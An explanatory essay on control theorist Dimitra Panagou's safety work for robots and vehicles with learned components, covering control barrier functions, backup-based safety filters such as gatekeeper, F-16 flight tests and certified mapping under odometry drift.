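# How Dimitra Panagou frames safety for autonomous systems with learned components

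## Dimitra Panagou and safety as staying inside a safe set

Dimitra Panagou is a control theorist at the University of Michigan. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a machine by measuring what it is doing and adjusting its commands. Panagou studies how to prove in advance that a machine will move safely, for example that a drone will not fly into a building or that a spacecraft will not strike the one it is docking with. Such machines increasingly contain parts trained on data, and engineers usually have no proof of what those parts will do. Panagou treats safety as a property of the machine's motion and aims to make that property hold whatever a trained part outputs.

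Panagou received her doctorate in mechanical engineering from the National Technical University of Athens in 2012 and joined Michigan's aerospace department in 2014. She has been Professor of Robotics since 2026, according to *Dimitra Panagou*, her profile page at Michigan's Automotive Research Center, though older biographies, including the one on her own website, still list her as Associate Professor. The papers listed on her laboratory's page, DASC Lab's *Dimitra Panagou*, cover machines ranging from satellites and docking spacecraft to road vehicles and teams of drones. Nearly all of these papers have several authors, so their claims are not hers alone. The statements she makes solely under her own name are mostly in short talk abstracts.

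### The definition

A machine's state is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position and speed. The control input is whatever the controller can command within physical limits, such as braking or thrust. A learned component is any part of the system fitted to data, such as a neural network that detects obstacles in a camera image or chooses a route.

*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), an overview of drone research with Panagou as last author, defines safety formally. The state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the control input. For each requirement, the designer writes a function h of the state that is zero or more when the requirement holds and negative when it does not. One function might measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and another the battery charge above some minimum. The safe set S is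 the set of states where all these functions are zero or more, and the goal is to keep x(t) in S from the start onwards. A set is forward invariant when a system that starts inside it remains inside it at all later times.

This standard is demanding, since a single excursion outside S counts as failure however well the machine performs on average. The machine is safe as long as its state never leaves S, whether its commands come from a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator. Engineers can therefore prove safety without understanding the network, provided that another module, called a safety filter, can change a dangerous command before it reaches the motors.

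Checking all future times directly is impossible in practice. The control barrier function, or CBF, replaces that check with a test the controller can run at each instant. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial review of the work Panagou and her co-authors have done on the subject, explain the principle: limit how fast h may fall. In its simplest form the condition is

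dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer picks. When h is large, the state is far from the edge of the safe set and h may drop quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of decline, and at h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h may no longer fall at all.

The condition keeps h from becoming negative because it ensures that e^(αt)·h never decreases. The derivative of that product is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), which is never negative under the condition. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so if h starts positive, it can decay towards zero but never reach it. With α equal to 1 per second, the machine can lose at most about 63% of its remaining margin in any one second.

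Garg and colleagues generalize this by allowing any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh, and by letting h change with time, as it must when obstacles move. In their definition, h is a CBF only if, at every state in the safe set, some control input within the machine's limits satisfies the condition. If h meets this requirement, and the controller always applies such an input and varies it smoothly enough, the safe set is forward invariant.

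### A car and a wall

Take a car 20 m from a wall, heading straight for it at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s².

The distance to the wall, d, is a poor choice for h on its own because it does not show whether the car can still avoid the wall. At 5 m and 10 m/s, the distance is still positive, but the car needs 10 m to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

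Subtracting the stopping distance fixes this. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from speed v travels v²/(2·5) before it stops, so let h = d − v²/10. This is the gap that would remain if the car braked as hard as it could from now. At the start, h = 20 − 10 = 10 m. With a gap of 5 m and a speed of 10 m/s, h = −5 m, which correctly indicates that the car can no longer stop in time.

If a is the car's acceleration, negative under braking, the distance shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance changes at rate va/5, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5). Full braking keeps h constant. At 10 m/s, coasting lowers h by 10 m every second, and accelerating lowers it faster. With α at 1 per second and h at 10 m, the condition lets h fall by at most 10 m/s, so the car may coast or brake but not accelerate. At 15 m and the same speed, h is 5 m and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. At 10 m and the same speed, h is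 zero and the car must brake fully. This h is a valid CBF because full braking is always available to the car and satisfies the condition at every state where h is zero or more.

The constant α sets how early the controller intervenes. At the starting position, the car would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² with α at 0.5, but could accelerate at up to 5 m/s² with α at 2. In theory, all these settings keep the car from hitting the wall. In a real car whose brakes lag, a higher α leaves less room for error because the controller intervenes later.

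A valid CBF is much harder to find for most machines than for this car, and Garg and colleagues list that difficulty first among their open challenges. The car with h = d shows two of the others. The first is that the rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the brakes affect distance only through speed. Control theorists say that such a constraint has high relative degree. A standard fix, the higher-order CBF, builds a second function from the first (here d − v, with constants of 1 per second) and imposes the same kind of condition on it. At the starting state, this again means that the car may not accelerate. But at 10 m and 10 m/s, which is still acceptable under both functions, it requires braking at 10 m/s², twice what the car can do. The second challenge is therefore limits on the input, which the standard method ignores. Much of the review consists of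 constructions that account for them.

Uncertainty is the other large problem. If the controller has only an estimate of the state, with a known maximum error, Garg and colleagues have it keep a margin large enough to absorb that error. This works when somebody can supply the maximum, but it is often unclear who could do so for a neural network that reads a camera image. In their review, they also concede that a CBF controller is "myopic", in that it picks the best input for the present instant and may leave the machine where only a violent correction can keep it safe. The group has versions that look ahead along the predicted path and adjust sooner.

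### What Panagou has said, 2021 to 2026

In the abstract for her talk at Boston University's *CISE Seminar* on 5 November 2021, Panagou described controllers that respect limits on state, time and input together. The machine has to stay in its safe set and reach a goal by a deadline. In an example from the review, two robots swap corners of a square arena within a fixed time while going around a central disc and keeping a minimum distance from each other. In the underlying theory, stronger actuators or a later deadline enlarge the region of starting states from which the guarantee holds.

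Panagou's (2023) talk at Georgia Tech on 31 March 2023, *Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Multi-Agent Safety via Trust Adaptation*, was about robots that share space with others that may not cooperate. Panagou again discussed state, time and input constraints, with spacecraft as a further application if time allowed. "Tunable" refers to quantities like α, which the controller can adjust while it runs so that the robot is no more cautious than it needs to be. Presumably trust guides the tuning, so that a robot can pass closer to a neighbour that has behaved predictably.

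Panagou (2024) took a wider view in *Towards Safe and Resilient Autonomy using Synergistic Control, Estimation and Learning*, a plenary lecture in Milan on 17 December 2024 at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control (CDC), an annual meeting of control theorists. In the abstract on the CDC 2024 site, she attributed the open problems to an uncertain environment and to constraints, including limited sensing, computation and communication. She proposed a framework that joins control, planning and learning. The conference streamed its plenaries live, but no recording or slides of hers seem to be public. Even less is available for her keynote at the robotics conference ICRA on 22 May 2025, which ICRA 2025's *Keynote Sessions* (2025) lists only by its title, "Reliable and Resilient Multi-Robot Systems".

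Panagou is due to give a talk, *Safety assurance with AI in-the-loop*, at a workshop at CDC 2026, where workshops take place on Monday 14 December 2026. In the two-sentence abstract, she announces recent work on quantifying the uncertainty of learning-enabled systems by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into an error bound. She connects this work to safety-critical controllers for aircraft that take off and land vertically. The preliminary programme, *Confirmed Speakers* from the IEEE Technical Committee on Aerospace Control, lists the talk in the afternoon under runtime safety and resilience. The committee's organisers intend to make slides and summaries available afterwards, which may give more detail than the abstract.

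Panagou mentions constraints and uncertainty in all four abstracts over these five years, and in those of 2021, 2023 and 2024 she describes the goal as "provably-correct" methods or systems. Up to 2024, she presents learning as one of the tools, alongside estimation and control, with which she hopes to build safe systems. In the 2026 abstract, the learned system itself has errors that someone must measure and contain, and she writes of "safety assurance" instead of "provably-correct" methods or systems. Two sentences are weak evidence that her outlook has changed, and she may have fitted the abstract to the workshop's theme. But a Michigan profile, MICDE's *Dimitra Panagou*, also lists safety-critical systems with "AI-in-the-loop components" among her ongoing projects.

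*Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Panagou co-authored with 22 others, gives one reason why learned components need monitoring. Data from physical systems is expensive to collect and label, scarce for failures, and almost absent for catastrophic ones, so a component trained on it will have had very few examples of the situations in which safety is at stake. Because the survey presents the position of a large group, it is little evidence of Panagou's own emphasis.

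In this work, "AI" means a trained module inside a vehicle or robot. Panagou's abstracts and her group's papers are about physical machines, and they aren't evidence of her views on advanced AI in general.

### Several problems under one name

A drone that avoids every obstacle can still crash if its battery runs out. Naveed and colleagues call safety "multifaceted" for reasons like this, and divide their work into contingency planning, resilience against adversaries, and robustness to uncertainty and disturbances.

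Contingency planning means that the robot always has a safe fallback. The group's main method for this, gatekeeper, lets a drone commit to a stretch of its planned path only if a safe backup manoeuvre is available from the end of that stretch. In a variant for managing energy, the acceptable states are those with charge left in the battery, and the place of safety is a region around the charging station. The drone continues its task only while it can still reach that region. When several drones share one station, the planner also keeps a minimum time between their visits and calls a drone back early if two visits would be too close together.

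Safety can also mean resilience to adversaries, which has little to do with collisions. In a leader-follower team, the followers converge on a value that the leaders send out, and a compromised robot can disrupt this by broadcasting false values. The followers can still reach the right value if the network has enough redundant connections, a property called strong r-robustness. This property depends on the whole network and is hard to write as a formula, but the group built a constraint from it that lets the robots move only in ways that keep the network robust enough. The group then flew eight small quadrotors under this constraint.

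Safety guarantees can be weaker under uncertainty. In one project, a team of drones keeps formation around a walking person using estimates of the person's position and their own. The controller increases the minimum distance between drones according to the estimated error. The drones then avoid collisions "with high probability", whereas the original definition required them to do so at all times.

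Naveed and colleagues list nine methods with hardware experiments, on teams of one to eight drones. These experiments have some value because many results in the field are tested only in simulation. However, the list gives platforms and team sizes but not the number of trials or failures, so it shows that the methods run on real drones in real time, but not how often they would fail.

### Who writes the safe set down?

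All of these guarantees depend on a function h that somebody has written. If h leaves out something that matters, the machine is still dangerous even though the proof is valid. In the car example, h covers only the wall, so a controller could satisfy it perfectly and still run over a cyclist who crosses in front of the wall.

*Robot safety under uncertainty from “intangible” specifications* (2025), a workshop at the ICRA conference where Panagou gave her keynote, took this as its theme. Its organisers wrote that safe-control methods, including CBFs, commonly rely on explicit mathematical constraints and known models, whereas many real requirements are implicit, abstract or incomplete. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University gave the example of a robot arm handing someone a sharp object, which should turn the sharp edge away from the person. Bajcsy wrote in the workshop abstract that a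 set of states can in theory express almost any requirement, but engineers have found it hard to write down the subtler ones, which has kept the method in highly controlled settings.

The drone papers offer a partial answer. They express more requirements as safe sets than one might expect. Remaining energy, the robustness of a communication network, and the error a drone accumulates when it tracks its position by camera all become inequalities that a controller can enforce. The network case is the most persuasive, since network robustness did not look like a region of state space until the group formulated it as one. Naveed and colleagues also describe what they call the perceived safe set, which the robot builds in flight from its sensor data. The designer supplies a rule such as "stay in space the sensors have shown to be free" and does not need a map of every obstacle beforehand.

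That helps with what is unknown but does little for requirements that are vague. A depth camera can detect that a region is empty, but not that a knife is pointing the wrong way or that a patient would find an approach from behind frightening. Each requirement that does become an inequality also makes the controller's task harder, because a single control input has to satisfy all of them together. If a car must stop short of a wall and also avoid being hit from behind, there may be no brake setting that does both.

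Some of the workshop's speakers turned to machine learning for such requirements. Necmiye Ozay, also at Michigan, proposed inferring logical rules from human demonstrations, and learning preferences among behaviours so that one that breaks a rule never ranks above one that keeps it. Bajcsy wants to combine generative AI models with control-theoretic safety methods. Machine learning may well be the only way to handle requirements like the one about the knife, but it weakens the main appeal of the approach in Panagou's work, which is that the guarantee does not depend on the learned parts being right. If a model learns h from data, the safe set is itself the output of a learned component, and a proof that the machine stays inside that set ensures safety only to the extent that the model learned h correctly.

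## Safety filters around learned planners and controllers

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, can produce a planner that drives or flies well, but it does not prove that the planner is safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, April 2026) starts from this problem and describes the usual remedy, which is to leave the planner unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the machine. The paper reviews three such filters, and Panagou is its last author. Kim, Menon and colleagues call the planner the nominal policy, which pursues the task and may or may not be safe.

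### Choosing the closest safe command

The CBF condition, which limits how fast h may fall, permits some inputs at each state and forbids others. A CBF filter picks the permitted input closest to the one the nominal policy asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all inputs u within the machine's limits, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_nom is the nominal command. For most vehicle models, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step.

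In the earlier example of a car moving at 10 m/s, 20 m from a wall, the condition permits any acceleration of zero or less. The filter therefore reduces a requested acceleration of 1 m/s² to zero and leaves a request to brake at 2 m/s² unchanged. At 15 m and the same speed, it replaces both requests with braking at 2.5 m/s², the least braking the condition allows.

According to *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), this optimisation always has a solution if h is a valid CBF and some regularity conditions hold. If h is not valid, the machine can reach a state where no available input satisfies the condition, so the filter has no safe command to send.

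### Why limited inputs cause trouble

For the car, subtracting the stopping distance was enough to account for the limited brakes. Most machines have no such simple formula. The general method is to solve a partial differential equation, and the computation required grows very rapidly with the number of state variables.

Agrawal's doctoral thesis, *Architectures for Safe Autonomy* (2025), which Panagou supervised, includes one way around this problem. The method shrinks the safe set in steps until it reaches an inner set that the controller can keep invariant with the inputs it has. But in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) still describe finding a valid barrier function as challenging when there are several constraints and limited inputs.

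With a backup policy, the designer doesn't have to search for a formula. The designer instead supplies one manoeuvre that is known to work, such as braking to a stop or hovering, and a terminal set of states where the machine can stay safely for as long as the manoeuvre continues. A computer then simulates the manoeuvre from the current state. If the simulated path stays in the safe set and ends in the terminal set, the manoeuvre can still keep the machine safe. A few seconds of simulation cover all later times, because the backup policy keeps the machine in the terminal set once it gets there.

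### Backup CBF, MPS and gatekeeper

The three filters in the review all need a backup policy but use it differently.

Backup CBF uses the simulation to construct h. At each state, h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path, including the margin at the end for being inside the terminal set. For the car facing the wall, the gap during full braking is smallest when the car has stopped, so h is d − v²/10, as in the hand calculation. The filter then solves an optimisation like the one above, with a constraint for each of many points along the path, and never switches to the backup policy.

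Model Predictive Shielding, or MPS, makes a yes-or-no decision. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, designed it for neural network controllers trained in a simulator. At each update, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates a candidate trajectory, which follows the nominal policy until a switching time and the backup policy after that. In MPS the switching time is always one update interval, for example 0.1 s.
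2. It checks that the candidate stays in the safe set throughout and ends in the terminal set. A candidate that passes is valid.
3. If the candidate is valid, the nominal policy keeps control until the next update. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou introduced gatekeeper in a 2022 paper, *gatekeeper*, and the final version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2024. The method uses the same kind of candidate trajectory and the same check, but it tries many switching times up to a chosen horizon and commits to the candidate with the latest valid switching time. If no new candidate is valid, the machine continues along the last trajectory it committed to, which already ends in a backup manoeuvre. Safety is proved by induction, since the first committed trajectory is safe for all time and every update either keeps the current one or replaces it with another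 safe one.

The choice of switching time can matter a great deal. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. A crossing occupies the road from 10 to 16 m ahead, and another vehicle will reach it in 3 s. The planner wants to hold its speed, the backup policy is full braking, and the car must come to rest outside the crossing. (The car counts as a point here.)

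Model predictive shielding (MPS) simulates driving on for 0.1 s and then braking. The car would travel 1 m before braking and 10 m while braking, so it would stop 11 m ahead, inside the crossing. MPS rejects this plan and brakes now, which stops the car at the crossing's near edge. The backup control barrier function (backup CBF) also requires full braking, because even braking now leaves no margin between the stopped car and the crossing.

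Gatekeeper searches up to 1 s ahead, so it also simulates driving on for the full second before braking. The car would leave the crossing after about 1.7 s and stop at 20 m just as the other vehicle arrives. This candidate is valid, so the planner keeps control. With a search horizon of only 0.5 s, every delayed switch to braking would leave the car inside the crossing, and gatekeeper would brake as MPS does.

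The extra freedom makes the car's safety depend on the forecast for the other vehicle, because once the car has driven on, it can no longer stop before the crossing. If the other vehicle arrives after 1.5 s, it meets the car in the crossing. Under MPS, the car would not yet have reached the crossing.

### How often does each filter interfere?

Kim and colleagues call the problem at the crossing "safety evaluation on backup". This kind of filter judges the planner's command by whether a backup manoeuvre is available, not by whether carrying on would be safe. They consider this a structural weakness of all such filters, including gatekeeper, and say that searching over switching times reduces it.

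To make this precise, they compare the states in which each filter leaves the nominal command unchanged. In every state where MPS does so, gatekeeper does too, provided that gatekeeper's search horizon is at least one update interval and both filters run a fresh check at that moment. This holds because the one switching time that MPS tries is among those that gatekeeper tries.

The result for Backup CBF is weaker. It covers only states where Backup CBF is inactive at the state and at every nearby state from which the backup would work. From there the nominal policy can run at least briefly and still leave the backup available, which is all gatekeeper requires. At the edge of the inactive region that time may shrink to zero, so Kim and colleagues do not claim that gatekeeper accepts everything Backup CBF accepts. The proof also assumes a search over arbitrarily short switching times, whereas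 the working algorithm tries multiples of the update interval and could miss a very short switching time.

These statements apply only to single states. They don't imply that gatekeeper interferes less over a whole journey, because the machines end up in different places once the filters disagree. The evidence about whole journeys comes from simulations.

In the simplest example, a robot with a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s² in each direction has to avoid a disc. The planner follows a line on one side of the disc, and the backup policy steers to a line on the other side. Gatekeeper accepts the planner's command from a visibly larger set of positions than the other two methods, because it can let the robot carry on for a while before turning towards the backup line.

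In the second simulation, the robot is in a hallway with a side pocket where it can hide. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In the third, a car drives along a clear lane of a five-lane road. Another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the backup policy is to change to an empty lane beyond it. Each figure averages five trials with random starting conditions.

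| Filter | Hallway: time under nominal policy | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: time under nominal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| MPS | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, Backup CBF and MPS keep sending the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approaches. With gatekeeper, the robot hides for the first pass, then sets off once the filter finds that a later retreat will still work. On the highway, the car reaches the goal with all three filters, but Backup CBF and MPS start unnecessary lane changes. Gatekeeper's longer search took about 11 ms per decision on average in the hallway, or 1.3 ms with the candidates simulated in parallel, which matches MPS.

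I would expect gatekeeper to do well here, because Panagou's group invented it and built the scenarios to show this weakness. Five trials each is also very few. The bigger gap is that Kim and colleagues report no runs in which the prediction of the obstacle's motion is wrong. In the hallway, gatekeeper looks up to 10 s ahead before the switch and another 12 s after it, so it needs to predict that motion up to 22 s ahead.

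### The original gatekeeper experiments

Agrawal and colleagues tested gatekeeper on a simulated helicopter that follows the edge of a spreading wildfire for 50 minutes. The helicopter should fly at 15 m/s and stay about 100 m from the fire. A new thermal image arrives only every 10 s, and the filter has no map of how the fire will spread, only an upper limit of 8 km/h on its speed. The backup policy is to fly directly away from the fire, faster than it can spread.

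Without a filter, the helicopter entered the fire three times, reaching as far as 32 m inside. FASTER, an existing planner with safety constraints that the group adapted to the task, kept the helicopter out of the flames, but the fire surrounded it in a pocket. An adapted filter that continuously blends the planner's command with the backup command was safe but too conservative, and the helicopter averaged 240 m from the fire and a speed of 10 m/s. With gatekeeper, the helicopter never came closer to the fire than 49 m, and it averaged a distance of 108 m and a speed of 14.9 m/s.

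The group also simulated a quadrotor crossing 15 obstacle courses it had not seen before. They compared gatekeeper with a filter based on model predictive control (MPC), which solves a new trajectory optimisation at each step. Neither filter allowed a collision. The drone reached the goal in 13 courses with gatekeeper and in 10 with MPC, and gatekeeper typically needed about a tenth of the computing time. Agrawal and colleagues call the flight speeds similar, which is true on average, but gatekeeper was slower in all five easy courses and faster in all five hard ones. In its worst easy course, gatekeeper averaged 0.35 m/s, compared with 0.90 m/s for MPC.

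A real quadrotor then flew through an obstacle course with all the computing on board, and it reached its goal without a crash.

### What the filter still has to trust

So the filter doesn't depend on how the planner works, but the proof depends on a correct model of the machine, reliable knowledge of the obstacles, a sound backup policy and a safe start. In *The Safety Filter*, a review from Princeton, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) defend such guarantees against the objection that they promise absolute safety. In their view, a guarantee states the conditions under which a system will avoid a particular class of failure. That seems right to me, so the conditions should be checked as carefully as the proof.

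Gatekeeper depends first on its model, because every check is a simulation. It can handle disturbances of known maximum size by keeping a margin around the simulated path. On the quadrotor, Agrawal and colleagues measured tracking errors of 5 to 10 cm in test flights and set the margin at 10 cm. They also checked trajectories with a simplified model of the drone, because communication delays on board made the more accurate one perform worse. These are sensible engineering choices, but the guarantee on the real drone rests partly on a few measurements. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026), with Panagou again as last author, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues regard the restriction to exact models or bounded disturbances as a real limit of the basic method. They replace the single simulation with many random ones and provide a guarantee that holds with a stated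 probability.

The proof assumes that any region the perception system reports as safe is safe, and that later measurements never contradict that report. For the wildfire, this means trusting the 8 km/h limit. The quadrotor treats everything it has not yet seen as an obstacle, which works on a static course. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that if obstacles could move at up to some known speed, the region the quadrotor can count as free might quickly shrink to nothing.

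A backup policy may not exist. A drone can hover until its battery runs down, but a machine in a crowded, changing environment may have no manoeuvre that is always safe. If there are several requirements, the designer needs either one manoeuvre that satisfies them all or a safe way to switch between manoeuvres. Engineers could train the backup policy too, but the guarantee would then depend on a learned component again unless someone proved that the trained policy works.

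The machine must also begin with a valid trajectory. In the wildfire simulation, running the backup policy from the start was enough to provide one.

Even when all four conditions are met, the filter does not improve the quality of a bad plan. Agrawal and colleagues note that a planner could make the drone jerk back and forth without leaving the safe set, and gatekeeper would not prevent it.

### A fighter jet and a pilot trying to break the rules

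Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from outside Panagou's group in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, they tested a backup-based filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The filter had to keep the aircraft between a minimum and a maximum altitude, keep it out of restricted airspace, and limit the g-forces on the pilot. Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

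Their filter mixes commands and solves no optimisation. It computes h from a simulated backup manoeuvre, as Backup CBF does, and sends the aircraft

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup works. The blending filter that proved so timid around the wildfire came from earlier work by Singletary and co-authors on racing drones, so this is a close relative of a method that gatekeeper had outperformed in simulation.

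The pilot deliberately tried to violate the limits. In one test, the pilot attempted to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot kept rolling towards the restricted airspace for about 25 seconds while the filter held the jet parallel to the boundary. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points, flown over five flights, as successes.

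The only violations were of the 4 g limit on g-force, which the measured value exceeded by fractions of a g. The filter enforced this limit just by capping the command. That is enough in the simplified model, where the aircraft never overshoots a command, but the real aircraft did. Although harmless, the overshoot clearly shows that a guarantee that holds in the model can fail on the real aircraft.

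I think these flights are strong evidence that a backup-based filter can run on a fast, full-size aircraft and withstand commands meant to defeat it. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers. The X-62 can fly under an AI pilot, but a human flew these tests, and a neural network might change its commands faster than a human can. The limits were also fixed numbers known before take-off, so the filter did not have to detect obstacles. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that is turning this research into products.

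### The cost of caution

A robot that never moves is easy to keep safe. Hsu and colleagues point out that finding some safe set is usually not hard, but finding one large enough to be useful is hard. They recall prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

Gatekeeper is less cautious than the other methods in the tests above, but it still rejects some safe trajectories. The real quadrotor is 30 cm wide but would not enter a 45 cm gap, because the margins for its map and its tracking error raised the required width to about 58 cm. In one flight, the filter rejected the planner's route nine times before accepting one. More cautious safety assumptions also reduce performance. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the fire's assumed top speed to 16 km/h, the helicopter flew 37% farther from the fire on average and 19% slower.

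Longer searches help only up to a point. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like MPS when its horizon is too short or its switching times are too far apart, and that a poor backup policy makes all three filters overcautious. On the F-16, the filter began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against it. The team could have damped the bobbing with stronger blending, but did not want to take more control away from the pilot.

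A learned filter can also be overcautious because its input leaves out relevant information. Some robots compress each camera image into a short list of numbers and apply a learned filter to that list. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) show in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if a safe situation and a dangerous one end up with the same numbers, the filter must treat them alike, so it can refuse the dangerous action only by refusing the safe one as well. They group similar situations and actions together and measure the share of safe actions that fall into a group with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least that share to avoid accepting any dangerous action in the data.

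They then compared three designs on a visual navigation task, all calibrated to the same limit on the chance of accepting a dangerous action. A filter with its own image encoder, trained only on whether actions had turned out to be safe, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. It can recover details that the planner's encoder discards, but not anything missing from the robot's sensor data.

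## Perception and what a robot must know to stay safe

A safety filter works from an estimate of the machine's state rather than its true state. Other software computes that estimate from sensor data, and usually builds a map from the same data. If the map puts a wall 20 m ahead when it is really 9 m ahead, a car that needs 10 m to stop can pass every check and still crash. For a proof about the controller to apply to the real machine, someone therefore has to state how wrong the estimate and the map may be, and then show that the errors never exceed that limit.

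### From the controller back to the camera

Agrawal organises the thesis around this demand. In a robot, information flows from the sensors through perception and planning to the controller, but Agrawal argues that safety requirements flow in the opposite direction. Because the controller's commands determine how the machine moves, Agrawal starts there, identifies the assumptions in the controller's proof, and then designs the planner and perception software to satisfy them.

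Even when each module works correctly, the robot as a whole can lack a safety guarantee because the modules don't fit together. For example, a planner may assume that it is given the exact position and size of every obstacle, while the perception software outputs a range of possible positions with probabilities.

In one of Agrawal's remedies, the planner must keep its path inside a shrunken copy of the safe set. The controller that follows the path has a proven limit on how far the robot can stray from it, and the set is shrunk by more than that limit. A four-legged robot and a wheeled rover both got around two rectangular obstacles this way. Gatekeeper needs less special structure, but its proof still assumes that any space the map marks as free really is free.

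Agrawal finds that researchers working on mapping and localisation have mostly pursued accuracy and often don't indicate how large the error could get while the robot is running. A map that is never more than 20 cm off is more useful for a safety proof than one that is typically 5 cm off but has no known maximum error.

### Turning an estimation error into a margin

The car in the earlier example is moving at 10 m/s, is an estimated 20 m from the wall, and needs 10 m to stop. If the distance estimate can be off by up to 2 m, the wall may be only 18 m away, so the guaranteed margin is 8 m instead of 10 m. If the speed estimate can also be off by 0.5 m/s, the car may need 11 m to stop, and the margin falls to about 7 m.

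Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, use the same reasoning for any machine:

h(true state) ≥ h(estimate) − γM

Here M is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state, and γ is the most that h can change per unit of error. If the controller keeps the right-hand side at zero or more, the true state is safe too.

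With α at 1 per second, the filter lets a car coast if its margin is 10 m, but the smaller margin of 8 m forces it to brake at 1 m/s² or harder, even if the wall really is 20 m away.

An observer is software that estimates a system's state. Engineers often design the controller as if it had the true state, then use the observer's estimate instead. Agrawal and Panagou show that this can be unsafe even without noise, because the estimate takes time to settle. In their simulation of a simple system with no disturbances, a standard CBF filter running on the estimate let the system cross its limit. They propose two ways to design the observer and controller together, and both kept the system safe.

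One approach uses an observer whose error provably shrinks over time to a level set by the noise, so the margin shrinks too. If the error decays faster than α lets the machine approach the boundary, the running check needs no margin, but persistent noise rules that out. The other approach needs only a region that is sure to contain the true state. The controller picks a command that satisfies the CBF condition everywhere in that region, which for the car means at every distance from 18 to 22 m. The region can have any shape, but the direction of each input that makes the machine safer must be the same for every state in it.

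Both controllers solve an optimisation problem that assumes unlimited control inputs, so the results don't show that a car with ordinary brakes will always have a suitable command available.

They also tested the region-based method on a small quadrotor told to fly a figure of eight that crossed a physical barrier. With a standard CBF filter, the drone slowed down near the barrier but still hit it, while the new controller kept it clear. To get a bound, they assumed that the true state always lay within the observer's 99.8% confidence interval, though such an interval should miss it about one time in 500. The drone also used an external motion-capture system, which few robots have outside a laboratory.

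### A map that forgets

Many robots that navigate by camera estimate their position by adding up small movements between images, a method called visual odometry. The errors add up too, so the estimated position drifts. Agrawal, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* that this makes a map less reliable in two ways, because the software records an obstacle using a slightly wrong position and later checks whether a spot is free using a position with a different error.

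To avoid a collision, the robot needs only the obstacles' positions relative to itself, so their method, which also appears in the thesis, doesn't try to determine the robot's position in the building. The error between two consecutive images is small. With each new image, the software shifts the known free space to match the robot's movement. It then shrinks that space by the largest distance that the error in this one step could have displaced a point, so a map that was correct before the step stays correct.

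In one version, the map is a grid that stores the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle, and the update is a subtraction:

new distance = old distance − r

where r is the largest possible displacement at that point. It is bigger for faraway points, because a rotation error of 0.1° moves a point 10 m away by 1.7 cm but a point 1 m away by less than 2 mm. Suppose r is 0.5 mm per image, at 30 images per second. A spot 1 m from the nearest obstacle then stops counting as free after about 67 seconds, unless the camera sees it again.

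Agrawal and colleagues shrink the free space instead of enlarging the obstacles, because the obstacles could only grow and might eventually fill the whole map. Space removed from the free region becomes unknown, and the robot can look at it again.

They tested this on eight digital replicas of indoor rooms, with artificial drift typical of good camera-based systems. Besides the distance grid, they tried a map that describes free space as a collection of polyhedra. They compared each certified map with a standard one and with one that follows a simple forgetting rule. The table gives the range across the eight rooms at the lower of two noise settings.

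| Map | Obstacle points wrongly inside free space | Claimed free volume |
|---|---|---|
| Polyhedra, standard | 6.9–19.2% | 17.6–63.3 m³ |
| Polyhedra, last 2 seconds only | 0.02–0.92% | 3.6–15.7 m³ |
| Polyhedra, certified | 0.0002–0.0047% | 2.6–12.5 m³ |
| Distance grid, standard | 35.3–62.0% | 23.2–110.9 m³ |
| Distance grid, within 3 m only | 4.7–34.4% | 23.0–51.5 m³ |
| Distance grid, certified | 0.015–2.4% | 3.8–31.5 m³ |

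The certified maps are far more reliable but much smaller. With polyhedra, they kept between 5% and 20% of the volume that the standard map marked as free, although some of that volume was not actually free. The remaining errors come partly from cutting off the tails of the error distribution. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that inconsistent data around thin objects, such as plant leaves and chair legs, also causes errors in the distance grid.

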